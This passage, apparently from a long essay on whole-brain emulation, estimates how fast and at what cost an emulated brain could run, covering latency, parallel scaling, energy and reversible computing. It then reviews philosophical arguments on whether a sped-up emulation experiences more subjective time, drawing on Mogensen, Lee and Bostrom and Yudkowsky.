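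The analogue BrainScaleS wafer, which doesn't compute in time steps, already runs at 10,000 times real time. That is faster than the 6,700 times that Hanson's cycle count gives with 0.1-millisecond steps. But signals still take time to travel. At the wafer's speed, a 1-millisecond delay in the brain lasts 100 nanoseconds, in which a signal can cover about 15 metres. At a million times real time, the same delay lasts 1 nanosecond, and a signal can cover only about 15 centimetres.

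### The size of the machine

Hanson's other estimate compares signal speeds. Nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres per second. An electronic signal travelling at half the speed of light covers 150 million metres per second, about a million times faster than the fastest fibres and 300 million times faster than the slowest. If signal delays limit an emulation's speed, Hanson takes this ratio as the maximum speedup for a machine the size of a brain. A smaller machine could run proportionally faster.

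By the same reasoning, a larger machine has to run slower. Take a fibre of length ℓ that carries signals at speed v, so that a signal takes ℓ/v to reach the other end. In a machine k times the size of the brain, with everything laid out in the same proportions, the matching path has length kℓ. An electronic signal with speed c takes kℓ/c to cross it. An emulation with speed factor s needs the signal within ℓ/(vs), so

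s ≤ (c / v) × (1 / k) = (speed of electronic signal / speed of nerve signal) × (size of brain / size of machine)

For a brain 15 centimetres long, this gives the following ceilings.

| Size of machine | Ceiling set by the fastest fibres | Ceiling set by the slowest fibres |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m (a large computer hall) | 1,900 | 450,000 |
| 10 m | 19,000 | 4.5 million |
| 1 m | 190,000 | 45 million |
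| 15 cm (a brain) | 1.25 million | 300 million |

Under a uniform speedup, every signal has to arrive on time, so the fastest fibres set the limit. If the fastest fibres that mattered to an emulation carried signals at 12 metres per second instead of 120, every figure in the middle column would be ten times higher.

Fibre length drops out of the formula because the layout is proportional. A long connection has to cross more of the machine, but it also has more time to do so, since the signal in the brain took longer too. If a programmer scattered the neurons around a 100-metre hall, two neurons with a delay of 0.1 milliseconds between them might end up at opposite ends. A signal needs 667 nanoseconds to cross the hall, so the ceiling would drop from 1,900 times real time to 150. To run at 1,900, the machine would have to keep those two neurons within about 8 metres of each other.

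Real brains are fairly easy to divide among processors on a large scale, but harder on a small one. The OACM paper notes that connections within a brain area are orders of magnitude denser than connections between areas, so its program gives each area its own group of processors. But Schöfmann and colleagues found no local structure to exploit inside the randomly wired square-millimetre circuit.

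The formula also assumes that signals travel in a straight line and never stop at a switch. In the time LineShine takes for one hop, a signal could travel 160 metres, so in a small machine today, switches and software cause more delay than distance does. Engineers may be able to reduce those delays a great deal, but they can do much less about the delay from distance, because even if every signal moved at the speed of light, the ceilings would only double.

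If each of the 1.3 million Graphcore processors needed to emulate a human brain took up one litre, including its power supply and cooling, they would fill a cube 11 metres on each side, and the fastest fibres would limit the machine to about 17,000 times real time. The litre is a guess, but packing the same hardware into a thousandth of the volume would raise this limit only tenfold. A brain-sized machine would need far denser memory than anything available, and would have to get rid of its heat from a very small volume.

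The same problem comes up in a debate in the comments under *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*. An engineer who works on AI chips argues that dedicated hardware could run a brain-like network about a million times faster than a brain by giving every connection its own multiplier. The engineer assumes that a human reaction takes 300 milliseconds and passes through 187 layers of neurons. To be a million times faster, the hardware would have to finish in 300 nanoseconds. At ten clock ticks per layer and 6.25 billion ticks a second, it would need 299. The calculation allows for only one metre of cable.

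By the engineer's own figures, though, a network with 175 billion connections would need as much silicon as 310,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors, and a human brain has several hundred times as many connections. One metre of cable could not link that much hardware. Another commenter calculates that 10^15 multipliers would cover about two square kilometres. If a signal had to cross the whole area on every tick, the clock would be limited to about 300,000 ticks a second, only 300 times the rate the engineer assumes for the brain. The engineer replies that nobody would build it as one chip with one clock. That is true, but using separate clocks would not make distant signals arrive any sooner.

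### Splitting one brain across many processors

How close a machine could get to these ceilings depends on how finely it can divide up one brain. Estimates in forum discussions vary widely. One optimist would cut the brain into small cubes and give each cube its own machine, which would exchange data only with its six neighbours. He or she thinks a million machines might give a speedup of 500,000, or even more than a million, because each machine's data would fit in fast memory. A sceptic replies that neurons depend on other neurons, so once there is about one processor per neuron, nearly all the processors are idle and extra hardware is only useful for running more brains. A third estimate puts the limit at 100 to 1,000 times real time with the interconnects available at the time.

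The optimist and the sceptic are partly talking about different things. Senk and colleagues distinguish a simulation's speed, which compares it with real time, from its speedup, which compares it with the same job on one processor. The optimist's 500,000 is a speedup. If one machine needed a year to simulate a minute of brain activity, a speedup of 500,000 would bring the simulation only to about real time. The optimist could therefore be right about the million machines, and the sceptic could also be right that the gains stop soon afterwards.

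A simple formula shows how both can happen. If one processor would need a time W to do all the work in a step, then P processors need roughly

T = W/P + L

where L is again the time for the exchange. As long as W/P is much larger than L, doubling the number of processors nearly halves the time. Once W/P is smaller than L, further doubling achieves very little, and it makes things worse if more processors take longer to exchange their spikes. This is Amdahl's law, with communication as the part that doesn't speed up.

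Measured simulations show the gains running out at very different points.

| Simulation | Neurons per core, before and after adding cores | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Half a human brain, CerebroSim | 7,700 to 3,800 | Efficiency falls from 93 to 71 per cent |
| Marmoset cortex, OACM | 2,600 to 870 | 1.4 times faster on three times the cores |
| Marmoset cortex, NEST | 2,600 to 870 | 4 times slower on three times the cores |
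| Square millimetre of cortex, Graphcore | 13 to 7 | About 1.5 times slower on twice the cores |

The number of neurons per core evidently doesn't determine speed, since Graphcore's processors work well with far fewer than the others. They have very fast memory, and data has only a short distance to travel. Software also matters. Going from 58 nodes to 174 raised NEST's run time on the marmoset model from 72 seconds to 295, but cut OACM's from 18 seconds to 13.

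The marmoset runs also show why the latency ceilings shouldn't be taken as predictions. They simulated 1.5 seconds of brain time, and even the fastest was nearly nine times slower than real time. Each step took almost 900 microseconds, hundreds of times longer than a message needs to cross a modern network, so most of that can't have been travel time. Processors also have to pack and sort spikes, look up synapses and wait for the slowest processor. In the program that OACM was based on, communication and waiting took up more than 70 per cent of the time on 174 nodes.

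The optimist's scheme of dividing the brain into cubes, one per machine, is possible in principle because the brain does send its signals through neighbouring tissue. But a million machines would form a block 100 machines long, and at LineShine's 1.07 microseconds per hop, a signal would take about 107 microseconds to cross it. The fastest fibres cross a 15-centimetre brain in 1.25 milliseconds, which limits the emulation to about 12 times real time, although the slowest fibres would allow 2,800 times. Smaller cubes also have more surface relative to their volume, so shrinking them reduces each machine's traffic less than its computing. If a cube's sides shrink to a tenth, its machine has a thousandth of the computing to do but still a hundredth of the traffic.

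Engineers can avoid the long chain of hops by letting each machine send directly to more of the others. OACM arranges its processes in a grid where each can send directly to any other in its row or column, so no message needs more than two hops. With a million machines, each could send directly to about 2,000 others instead of six. The drawback is a large number of very small messages, which networks handle badly. In CerebroSim, for example, each process sends spikes to an average of 19,000 others.

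The estimate of 100 to 1,000 times real time is based on bandwidth. It assumes that the cortex has 20 billion neurons, that each fires about once a second and that 5 per cent of connections run between distant regions. This gives roughly one gigabyte of long-distance traffic per second, or a terabyte per second at 1,000 times real time. Five LineShine nodes together have that much network capacity, so by this figure bandwidth would hardly be a problem. The figure is too low because many spikes have to reach thousands of machines, but LineShine has more than 20,000 nodes to share the load.

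Latency is a more serious obstacle at the top of that range. With hops of 1.07 microseconds, a machine could reach 1,000 times real time only if every connection between nodes had a delay of at least 1.07 milliseconds. That might be possible if each node held a whole neighbourhood of the brain and kept all the shorter connections inside it. But each node would then have to run its neighbourhood at 1,000 times real time, and the record for a single square millimetre is 22.7 times real time. With existing hardware, the lower end of the estimate looks much more believable than the upper end.

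More realistic neurons would make it worth using more processors. They take more calculation, so W is larger and it takes more processors to bring W/P down to L. Feng and colleagues cite the mouse cortex simulation on Fugaku, which uses many-compartment neurons, as scaling to more than 150,000 nodes. The added detail doesn't raise the maximum speed, and it might lower it. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that simulations run efficiently when processors send each other only the time and location of each spike. If an emulation also had to send chemical concentrations or the voltages of neighbouring branches between processors, each exchange would take longer.

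## What does extra speed cost?

Hanson expects the cost of running an emulation to rise in proportion to its speed over a very wide range. He calls the highest speed at which this roughly holds the "top cheap speed." Below that limit, an emulation running at 1,000 times real time costs about 1,000 times as much per hour as one running at real time, but it also experiences 1,000 subjective hours in that hour, so each subjective hour costs about the same. Above the limit, each subjective hour costs more.

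In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) thinks the cost of running an emulation is probably proportional to its speed, from at least a million times below human speed to a million times above it. *Scales* adds that the top speed at which this holds could be lower if energy and cooling are the main constraints. On today's computers that top speed is far lower, and in one measured case it was below real time.

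### Why cost could be proportional to speed

A subjective second takes the same calculations however quickly a computer does them. The 2008 roadmap's formula for simulations with fixed time steps makes this explicit. For one second of brain time, it adds the cost of updating the neurons, c₁N/Δt, to the cost of delivering their spikes, c₂FNp. The speed factor s appears in neither term. It comes in only when one asks what the computer must do per second of physical time:

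cost per physical second = s × (c₁N/Δt + c₂FNp)

In an emulated brain with 100 billion neurons, each with 10,000 synapses and firing once a second, the computer delivers 10^15 signals to synapses per second of brain time. If it updates every neuron in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, it also makes 10^15 neuron updates. At 1,000 times real time, it does 10^18 of each per physical second. If the work divides neatly, 1,000 times as many processors can do it, and each is needed for only a thousandth as long as it would take to emulate the same stretch of brain time at real-time speed. Hanson thinks the work would divide well because the brain is itself very parallel.

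Adding biological detail to an emulation can take more computation than speeding it up. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a real-time emulation needs about 10^18 operations a second if it uses simple spiking neurons, and about 10^22 if it models each neuron as many electrical compartments. Switching to the more detailed model therefore increases the computation as much as running the simpler one about 10,000 times faster.

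Because cost is proportional to speed, cheaper hardware also buys proportionally more speed. The roadmap calculated from the trends available in 2008 that the processing power a dollar buys grows tenfold every 3.7 to 6.4 years. At that rate, an emulation running at 1,000 times real time would cost what a real-time one had cost 11 to 19 years earlier. The faster trend was too optimistic. It implied that a million dollars would buy enough computing power for a spiking-neuron emulation by 2019, but LineShine, which leads the world supercomputer ranking, has only about twice that much computing power.

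### Why cost rises faster near the limit

Adding processors becomes inefficient when they spend much of their time waiting for messages. If one processor could do the work of a time step in time W, P processors take roughly W/P + L, where L is the time for exchanging spikes. The owner pays for all P processors for the whole step, so the step costs P × (W/P + L), or W + PL, in processor time. Each extra processor therefore adds L of wasted time to the bill, while the total work W stays the same.

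In terms of speed, this becomes

cost of a subjective second = (cost at low speed) / (1 − s/s_max)

where s_max is the speed the emulation would reach if calculation took no time at all. On a modern InfiniBand network, with an exchange at every 0.1-millisecond step, s_max is about 200.

| Speed factor | Cost of a subjective hour, compared with low speed | Cost of a physical hour, compared with real time |
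|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.1 times | 22 times |
| 100 | 2 times | 200 times |
| 180 | 10 times | 1,800 times |
| 198 | 100 times | 20,000 times |

If "nearly proportional" means within 10 per cent, the top cheap speed on this network is about 18 times real time, though the maximum is 200. Hanson guesses that the top cheap speed is about a million times real time and the absolute maximum perhaps a billion. His two guesses are consistent, because on a machine that could reach a billion, cost would still be almost proportional to speed at a million. By the same formula, a network would have to exchange spikes about 55,000 times faster than today's to have a top cheap speed of a million, and about 5 million times faster to have a maximum of a billion.

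The formula also underestimates the extra energy, because exchanges usually take longer as the number of processors grows. Senk and colleagues list results for the square-millimetre circuit on real machines. In 2018, going from three server nodes to twelve made the simulation 1.9 times faster and raised the energy per synaptic event, the delivery of one spike to one neuron, by 71 per cent. Even the faster run was slower than real time, so on those servers extra speed was already raising the energy per event before the simulation reached human speed. In 2022, adding a second node to newer servers made the simulation 1.26 times faster and raised the energy per event by 45 per cent.

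When adding processors no longer helps, engineers can still raise the clock rate of the existing ones. In conventional chips, faster switching generally needs a higher voltage, and the energy used in each switch grows with the square of the voltage. If the voltage had to rise in step with the clock rate, doubling the clock rate would quadruple the energy per operation and multiply the chip's power use by eight. Chips work only within a narrow range of voltages, so this method could provide a little extra speed, but far less than a thousandfold increase.

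Memory can cause a sudden jump in cost. An emulation needs the same number of bytes at any speed, but a faster one has to read them in less time. Schöfmann and colleagues set their record by keeping every synapse in memory on the chip itself, which responds orders of magnitude faster than external memory. But each of their processors holds less than a gigabyte, while an H100, a graphics processor widely used for AI, comes with 80 gigabytes of external memory. An emulation too fast for external memory might therefore need about 85 times as many chips just to store the same brain.

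### How much energy it would take

The Graphcore processors that hold the speed record used about 13 nanojoules per synaptic event. If a human brain has 10^15 synapses and each handles one event per second, a real-time emulation at that efficiency would need 13 megawatts. Senk and colleagues cite an estimate that biology needs 19 to 760 femtojoules per event, roughly 17,000 to 700,000 times less.

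| Energy per synaptic event | Real time | 1,000 times real time | 1,000,000 times real time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 nanojoules (Graphcore) | 13 megawatts | 13 gigawatts | 13 terawatts |
| 19 to 760 femtojoules (biology) | 19 to 760 watts | 19 to 760 kilowatts | 19 to 760 megawatts |

The thousandfold emulation's 13 gigawatts is the output of about a dozen large nuclear reactors. If electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, running the emulation costs $1,300 an hour in real time and $1.3 million an hour at a thousand times that speed. Each subjective hour costs $1,300 in both cases. At biological efficiency, a subjective hour would cost less than 8 cents.

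These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Many models assume 100 trillion synapses rather than 1,000 trillion, which would reduce the 13 megawatts to 1.3. Neurons in the square-millimetre circuit fire 3.2 times a second rather than once, and using that rate would raise the 13 megawatts to 42. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so if each event took 760 femtojoules, as the biological range allows, the brain could power only about 26 trillion events a second, far fewer than the example assumes.

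The Graphcore measurement also covers only the processors, not the host computer or the cooling. For one rival machine, Schöfmann and colleagues list 21 nanojoules per event, but only 9 when counting just the chip's own circuits, so a fuller measurement can more than double the result. The 13-nanojoule figure also excludes the energy used for learning and for sending spikes between the more than a million processors that a whole brain would need.

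The table also assumes that the energy per event stays the same at every speed. The server results show that this is wrong for a single machine pushed to its limit, but it is reasonable across different kinds of hardware. The analogue BrainScaleS wafer runs 10,000 times faster than biology and uses about 12 nanojoules per event, although only on a reduced version of the circuit. Better technology has usually improved both speed and efficiency. The 2018 servers used 440 to 760 times as much energy per event as the Graphcore processors, which run the circuit more than 50 times faster.

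### Computing slowly to save energy

A chip can waste less energy if its circuits change voltage more gradually. Ordinary chips lose energy in two ways. First, they erase information. A typical logic gate turns two inputs into one output, which generally isn't enough to recover both inputs. Each lost bit must release at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules of heat at room temperature. Second, they change voltages abruptly, which heats the wires.

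Reversible computing avoids the first loss by keeping enough information to run each calculation backwards, so the chip can undo intermediate results rather than erase them. Such a computation could in principle give off no heat, according to American Scientist's *Computers That Can Run Backwards* (2017). Adiabatic circuits reduce the second loss by changing voltages gradually. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that a researcher named Earley calculated exactly how the heat from a reversible computer falls as the computer slows down, and found that some heat always remains.

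Earley's simple rule, as reported by FirstPrinciples, is that halving a chip's clock rate cuts its energy use to a quarter. Two chips at half speed therefore do as much work as one at full speed, with half the energy. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the price of the second chip.

Hanson (2013), in *A Future Of Pipes*, works out the cheapest compromise. Suppose a buyer has N processors running at clock speed g. Each costs p to rent, and q sets the cost of its energy and cooling, which rises with g². The total cost is pN + qNg², and the amount of computing done is Ng. Dividing one by the other gives

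cost per operation = p/g + qg

The first term is large at low speeds, because the hardware does little work, and the second is large at high speeds. Their sum is lowest when they are equal, which means the buyer spends as much on energy and cooling as on hardware. Running the processors at twice this cheapest speed makes each operation cost 1.25 times as much, and running them at ten times the cheapest speed makes it cost about five times as much.

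The clock speed g is separate from the emulation's speed factor. The cheapest way to speed up an em would be to add processors and keep them all at their cheapest clock speed. Its owner would need to run each processor faster, at a higher cost, only when the brain's work could not be divided any further. Brief speedups are an exception, since an em that needed to think twice as fast for an hour could run its existing hardware faster at a 25 per cent premium instead of moving to a larger machine.

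Hanson expects reversible hardware to take over after about 2035, once the energy per gate operation has fallen to the minimum for erasing a bit. He thinks an emulation running at human speed on such hardware would use much less energy than a human brain. Because cooling would be a large expense, he also expects pipes to fill about half the volume of the emulations' cities.

The technology is still at an early stage. Science News' *Low power, high tech* describes Ice River, a chip from the startup Vaire Computing that uses reversible logic and gradual voltage changes. In the company's own test, it used around 30 per cent less energy than a traditional chip doing the same computations. A saving of that size would cut the real-time emulation's power use from 13 megawatts to about 9.

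### Heat makes the machine bigger

Cooling takes up space, and signals take longer to cross a larger machine. Signal travel time limits a machine one metre across to about 190,000 times real time, and this limit is inversely proportional to the machine's width. A brain-sized machine could in theory run more than a million times faster than real time, but only if someone could remove terawatts of heat from a few litres of hardware.

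Suppose engineers can remove 100 kilowatts from each cubic metre, roughly what the hottest server racks give off today. At 13 nanojoules per event, an emulation running at 1,000 times real time would fill a cube about 50 metres wide. Signals could cross that cube fast enough for 3,700 times real time. An emulation at 10,000 times real time would fill a cube 109 metres wide, which signals could cross fast enough for only about 1,700 times real time. Under these assumptions, cooling and signal delay together cap the speed at about 2,700 times real time.

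More efficient hardware raises this limit surprisingly slowly. Heat is proportional to speed, and the machine's width grows with the cube root of the heat. If each event takes energy E and engineers can remove heat h per cubic metre, it follows that

maximum speed ∝ (h/E)^(1/4)

Cutting the energy per event by a factor of 10,000 therefore makes the emulation only ten times faster. Even with the biological estimates of 19 to 760 femtojoules, the limit is about 30,000 to 77,000 times real time. These figures include only signal travel time, so delays in switches and software would lower them.

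Hanson argues that cooling a large machine is manageable, even though its surface grows more slowly than its volume. With a branching system of pipes, each doubling of a city's volume adds only the same small fraction of extra pipe, and the same geometry should work for a single large computer. If pipes took up half the space and doubled the machine's volume, it would be 26 per cent wider, and the speed limit set by signal travel would fall by about a fifth.

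### How slowly it pays to run

Slowing an emulation down also stops saving money eventually. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, explains the reasoning, which is Hanson's. An em that runs half as fast needs half as much computing power, but it needs just as much memory to store the state of its brain. Its cost per hour is therefore roughly

m + cs

where m is the cost of memory, c the cost of computing at real time and s the speed factor. Suppose memory costs $1 an hour and real-time computing costs $1,000. Slowing from real time to half speed cuts the total from $1,001 to $501. At a thousandth of real time the total is only $2, half of it for memory, and halving the speed again saves 50 cents. Hanson takes the point where the two costs are equal as the slowest speed that makes economic sense.

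He put that speed between a hundred-trillionth and a millionth of human speed, based on estimates of the brain's memory and computing capacity and on hardware prices at the time. His middle estimate was one ten-billionth, at which a subjective second takes more than 300 years. Grace notes that an em at that speed would have experienced about a year since the universe began. The range spans a factor of 100 million, so the middle estimate is very uncertain.

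How much slowing down saves also depends on the kind of memory the em uses. If the brain's state can be stored on cheap hard disks, memory costs very little, and slowing the em keeps saving money down to very low speeds. But disks are far too slow for an emulation running at human speed, which needs its synapses in fast memory attached to processors. Memory may then already be the main expense at real time.

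### A price in dollars

A 2026 forum post estimates that one human emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100-class processors and could run at up to about five times real time. At the current rental price of $2 per processor per hour, that would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. The author wrote the post with help from Claude, an AI model, and says that the ideas are the author's own but that Claude mostly wrote the appendices. The appendices include the detailed calculation behind these figures, so the assumptions deserve a careful check.

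The calculation starts with 86 billion neurons, each divided into five compartments, and 170 trillion synapses. Updating every synapse at every time step would take about 200,000 H100s for the arithmetic alone, or 400,000 to a million including the time spent reading synapses from memory. The post reduces this by using less precise numbers and by updating a synapse only when a spike reaches it, a sensible method that the fastest simulators of the square-millimetre circuit already use. With both changes, the arithmetic requires far fewer processors than storing the brain's 1 to 3.5 petabytes of data does, at 80 gigabytes per H100.

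If memory determines the size of the fleet, extra speed is almost free up to five times real time. The owner has to rent all the processors anyway, so at the central estimate of 20,000 processors and $40,000 an hour, a subjective hour costs $40,000 at real time and $8,000 at five times real time. Running more slowly would save little except electricity. At up to 700 watts each, 20,000 H100s draw up to 14 megawatts, which costs about $1,400 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Hardware is therefore by far the larger expense, whereas Hanson predicts an even split between hardware and energy for reversible machines.

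The lower estimates of fleet size depend on deleting the weakest 50–90% of the brain's synapses to save memory. Nobody has tested this on detailed brain simulations, and it seems especially risky when the aim is to preserve a particular person's memories. Without the deletion, the estimate is 40,000 processors. According to the appendix, the data needed for learning may also have to stay at full precision, which would bring total memory to 4.5 petabytes. That would take about 56,000 processors and cost $112,000 an hour, well above the post's range.

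The speed estimate looks optimistic too. With 20,000 processors, each handles 4.3 million neurons, and the post calculates that updating them takes about 11 microseconds per 0.1-millisecond step. That alone would limit the emulation to nine times real time, and the post allows the rest of the time for communication. A larger fleet could go faster but would cost more. The 11-microsecond figure assumes that the processors run at their peak rate, which brain simulations rarely approach. CerebroSim managed about 1 per cent of LineShine's ranked performance, although its simpler neurons require less arithmetic between memory reads. The human-scale model that ran 120 times slower than real time used 14,000 graphics processors, not many fewer than the post's central estimate. If the H100s reached a tenth of their peak rate, the emulation would run slightly slower than real time, and each subjective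 hour would cost about $44,000 instead of $8,000.

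## Does a faster emulation live through more time?

A faster emulation probably does live through more time, if emulations are conscious and if experience depends on how a brain's states follow one another rather than on how many seconds they take. An emulated woman running at 1,000 times real time would then have about six weeks of experience in a physical hour. Philosophers disagree about whether six weeks of pain in that hour would be worse for her than an ordinary hour of pain.

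### The same day at two speeds

Suppose a computer runs one subjective day of an emulated woman's life twice, once at real time and once at 1,000 times real time, which takes about 86 seconds. Both runs pass through the same states, so in each she checks the simulated clock at the same point in a dull meeting and later complains that the meeting dragged. Since she thinks, remembers and reports the same things in both runs, it is natural to conclude that the fast day feels as long to her as the slow one. If so, she would live through 1,000 subjective days in each physical day at the higher speed.

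This argument assumes that a computer could have experiences if it did the right processing, whatever it was made of, which many philosophers accept. It also assumes that the physical duration of the processing makes no difference, as long as the steps keep the same order and relative durations. Someone could accept the first assumption and still think that consciousness needs signals lasting a certain number of milliseconds.

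*The Subject in Subjective Time*, a bioethics master's thesis posted on the EA Forum, defends the premise about duration. If someone's brain functions slowed down but her experience kept its old pace, she would experience a conversation before it had taken place. The thesis compares this to jet lag and concludes that experience must keep pace with the functions that go with it. That seems right, although it doesn't rule out that experience stops above some speed.

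### The principle of subjective rate of time

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky propose a "principle of subjective rate of time", which says that when the duration of an experience matters morally in itself, it should be measured in subjective time. They ask whether an upload sentenced to four years in prison should serve four physical years or four subjective ones. At 1,000 times real time, the first sentence would last 4,000 subjective years, and the second would be over in about a day and a half of physical time. They also ask whether relieving a fast AI's pain is more urgent than relieving a human's, because the AI experiences a longer period of pain during each second of delay. Familiar ethical rules don't answer these questions, since human brains all run at about the same speed.

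Bostrom and Yudkowsky state the principle without arguing for it. The best support for it in *The Subject in Subjective Time* is a thought experiment from the cartoon *Rick and Morty*. A man wakes up in an arcade and learns that his whole life so far was a game that lasted a few minutes. In another version, he also played for a few minutes, but the machine gave him false memories of the decades before. The two versions feel the same when he wakes up, but the life he really went through seems to matter much more, and clock time can't explain why because both versions take the same physical time.

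### Theories of felt duration

The Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen, in *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025), thinks such intuitions are unreliable because nobody has a clear idea of what felt duration is. He distinguishes it from judged duration, which is only a belief about how long something lasted. A woman who was in pain for six minutes is no better off for believing it was five. He then considers two theories of felt duration that he finds plausible and asks whether what each describes could make a pain worse.

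Cognitivism is a theory of why time seems to slow down in accidents. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles per hour felt that the car took five minutes to stop, though it took a few seconds. According to cognitivism, the student's thoughts had sped up, so the events outside seemed slow by comparison. Mogensen accepts that felt duration in such cases may be the speed of thought relative to outside events, but he sees no reason why that should affect how bad pain is. If a man's thoughts race while his toothache stays the same, he doesn't seem to have any more toothache.

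Cognitivism also gives strange results for emulations. In a simulated room running at her own speed, the woman's thoughts would keep their usual proportion to events, so time would feel normal to her. When she watched a physical street, time would feel slow. It is hard to believe that looking at the street would make her headache a thousand times worse, so Mogensen is probably right that this proportion isn't what matters. But his conclusion about the toothache doesn't settle the case of emulations, because a uniform speedup speeds up the ache along with the thoughts. A throbbing tooth would throb a thousand times as often per physical second.

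*The Subject in Subjective Time*, a reply to an earlier version of Mogensen's paper, objects that people asked about faster thinking imagine the wrong thoughts speeding up, as in a racing mind. If someone's thoughts sped up one kind at a time, the world would at some point begin to look slow to her. The thesis tentatively suggests that the speedup would then have reached the thoughts that make up the person herself, so more would be happening to her in each second and her pain should count for more. This argument fits a uniform speedup well, since that speeds up every kind of thought, but it relies on a distinction between a person and her thoughts that is hard to make precise.

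The other theory that Mogensen considers treats experience as a series of frames, like a film. Some evidence for this is that people watching a spinning disk in steady light sometimes see it turn backwards, as wheels do on film. The philosopher Carla Merino-Rajme holds that each frame feels like one unit of time, so an event that fills more frames feels longer. An emulation running at 1,000 times real time would have 1,000 times as many frames per physical second, so on this theory it would also have 1,000 times the felt duration.

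Mogensen asks why the number of frames should matter. If the badness of pain depended on that number, it would be hard to say how bad pain was for a mind whose experience was continuous. If all of that experience counted as a single frame, eight hours of pain would be no worse than one second. This is less of a problem when comparing two runs of the same emulation, because both divide experience in the same way. But the frames could not simply be the computer's time steps, because then halving the time step from 0.1 to 0.05 milliseconds would double the amount of pain without changing anything the emulation thought or said.

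He finds two ways in which more frames might make a pain worse. Finer frames might pick out brief peaks of pain that coarser ones would average away, and intense pain may be disproportionately bad. This makes no difference to a uniform speedup, since the emulation feels the same peaks in both runs. Alternatively, each frame might be a short burst of experience with a gap of unconsciousness after it. If the bursts came more often but stayed the same length, pain would fill more of each second. With bursts of length x and gaps of length y, the pain could get worse by a factor of at most

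1 + y/x

If bursts and gaps were equally long, the factor could be at most 2. For it to reach 1,000, experience would have to fill no more than a thousandth of ordinary waking life. A uniform speedup would not produce any such increase, because it would shorten the bursts as much as the gaps, so pain would still fill the same share of each second.

*The Subject in Subjective Time* credits Michael St. Jules with pointing out an exception. If the bursts were instantaneous, one would have to count them instead of adding up their lengths, and a thousand times as many would mean a thousand times as much pain. The thesis describes this as unlikely.

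### Simone's recorded life

The last argument Mogensen criticizes is much closer to brain emulation. It starts from a thought experiment in which tiny probes record everything that happens in the nervous system of a woman named Simone, from birth to death. Engineers then simulate her life on computers running at different speeds, so one run takes less than an hour and another takes decades. Many people think every run contains the same amount of happiness and suffering, because it feels the same from the inside. Mogensen rejects two arguments for this view.

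One argument is that Simone could never tell which run she was in. Mogensen replies that this depends on which moments one compares. Thirty minutes after the start, Simone might be an old woman in the fast run and a newborn in the slow one. The runs match only if one pairs moments at the same point in her subjective life, which seems to assume that subjective time is the right measure. It is also not enough that some pairing exists. Suppose a simple mind with almost no memory feels constant pain for one second, and another feels the same pain for two seconds. Pairing each time t in the first with 2t in the second matches them perfectly, but two seconds of pain is surely worse than one.

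The example does show that two pains can be indistinguishable, in this sense, without being equally bad. It is less clear that the example supports measuring pain by clock time. If the longer pain involves twice as much brain activity, it is also twice as bad when measured by subjective time. If it involves the same activity at half the speed, which resembles Simone's case, it is no longer obviously worse.

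The other argument starts from the premise that every run carries out the same computation. The standard mathematical model of computation, the Turing machine, specifies the order of the steps but not how long they take. If the mind is such a computation, the time it takes should be irrelevant. Mogensen answers that leaving out time is a well-known weakness of these models, since real thinking happens in time and a full account of consciousness would have to include that.

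He is right that a model without timing is incomplete. But much of the timing that matters to a brain is relative, such as whether one signal reaches a neuron before another, and a uniform speedup preserves all of it. Only the ratio of brain time to physical seconds changes. Mogensen's reply leaves open whether this ratio affects the amount of experience, but it contains no positive reason to think it does.

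Measuring pleasure by the clock also implies that an operator could make Simone's happy life a thousand times better by running the same program a thousand times more slowly, even though she would notice no improvement. At Hanson's middle estimate of the slowest economical speed, one subjective second of pleasure would count as more than 300 years of it. This implication seems at least as hard to accept as anything that follows from measuring by subjective time.

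Mogensen discusses the argument with readers of *Why I’m skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, his summary of the paper for a general audience. One reader points out that lowering a processor's clock speed lengthens the wait between steps without slowing the signals inside it. If nothing is experienced during the waits, they are like time spent under anaesthetic, and the slow run contains no more experience than the fast one, even when measured in clock time. Clock time could then still be the right measure, despite the example of the 300-year second. But it would also follow that an emulation sped up by removing waits has more experience per physical hour. An emulation sped up with faster circuits would be different, because its active periods would get shorter too.

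### Lee's doubts about measuring experience

Mogensen thinks the clock gives the right measure of how long a pain lasts. Lee (2013), in *Subjective Duration*, doubts that any measure of duration can do what people want it to do. He asks readers to choose between two hour-long sessions of equally intense pain, one of which starts just after all the processing in the brain doubles in speed. Lee thinks the common-sense choice is the session without the speedup, because the fast one would be like two hours of pain. That choice seems to assume that a stretch of experience has its own felt length. Lee calls this "phenomenal duration" and argues that it does not exist.

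His evidence comes partly from illusions. An unusual sound that interrupts a series of identical ones seems to last longer than the others. If experience had a single felt length, everything else the listener perceived at that moment should stretch too, but a light flickering at the same time doesn't seem to flicker more slowly. This is a reasonable objection to a single inner measure of time in ordinary brains, but it has little bearing on a uniform speedup, which affects sight, hearing and everything else together.

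Lee's more fundamental reason is his view that experience consists of "atoms", each of which presents a short stretch of events all at once. A listener who hears one note after another has a single experience of the sequence, including its order and duration. Felt duration therefore belongs to individual atoms, and five minutes of experience is a series of atoms with no additional felt length.

Lee argues against measuring felt duration by how much information passes through experience each second. He points out that hearing picks up much finer timing than vision, but time doesn't pass more slowly in hearing. Closing one's eyes removes a great deal of information without making time speed up. He allows that the brain might use the flow of information to estimate how much time has passed, but that would not make the flow itself a feeling of duration.

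If Lee is right, five minutes of constant pain may itself be no different in a fast brain than in a slow one. Both people feel the same intensity at every moment. The person with the faster brain might have more thoughts, and might feel afterwards that the pain had lasted longer, but those differences are in her other mental states. Lee admits that this is hard to accept, but making a patient remember a long pain as a short one doesn't seem to make it any less bad, and some pain is so disorienting that it leaves no impression of its length.

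The argument works best for constant pain, where any moment is interchangeable with any other. In one physical hour, an emulation running at 1,000 times real time would have about forty breakfasts and weeks of conversation and work. No pairing of moments could match all of that to one ordinary hour. So even if Lee is right that experience has no overall felt length, the fast emulation would still have many more different experiences. Lee does accept that people have impressions of duration when they look back, and the emulation's impressions would also follow its own clock, since it would remember six weeks.

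### What flicker tests show about animals

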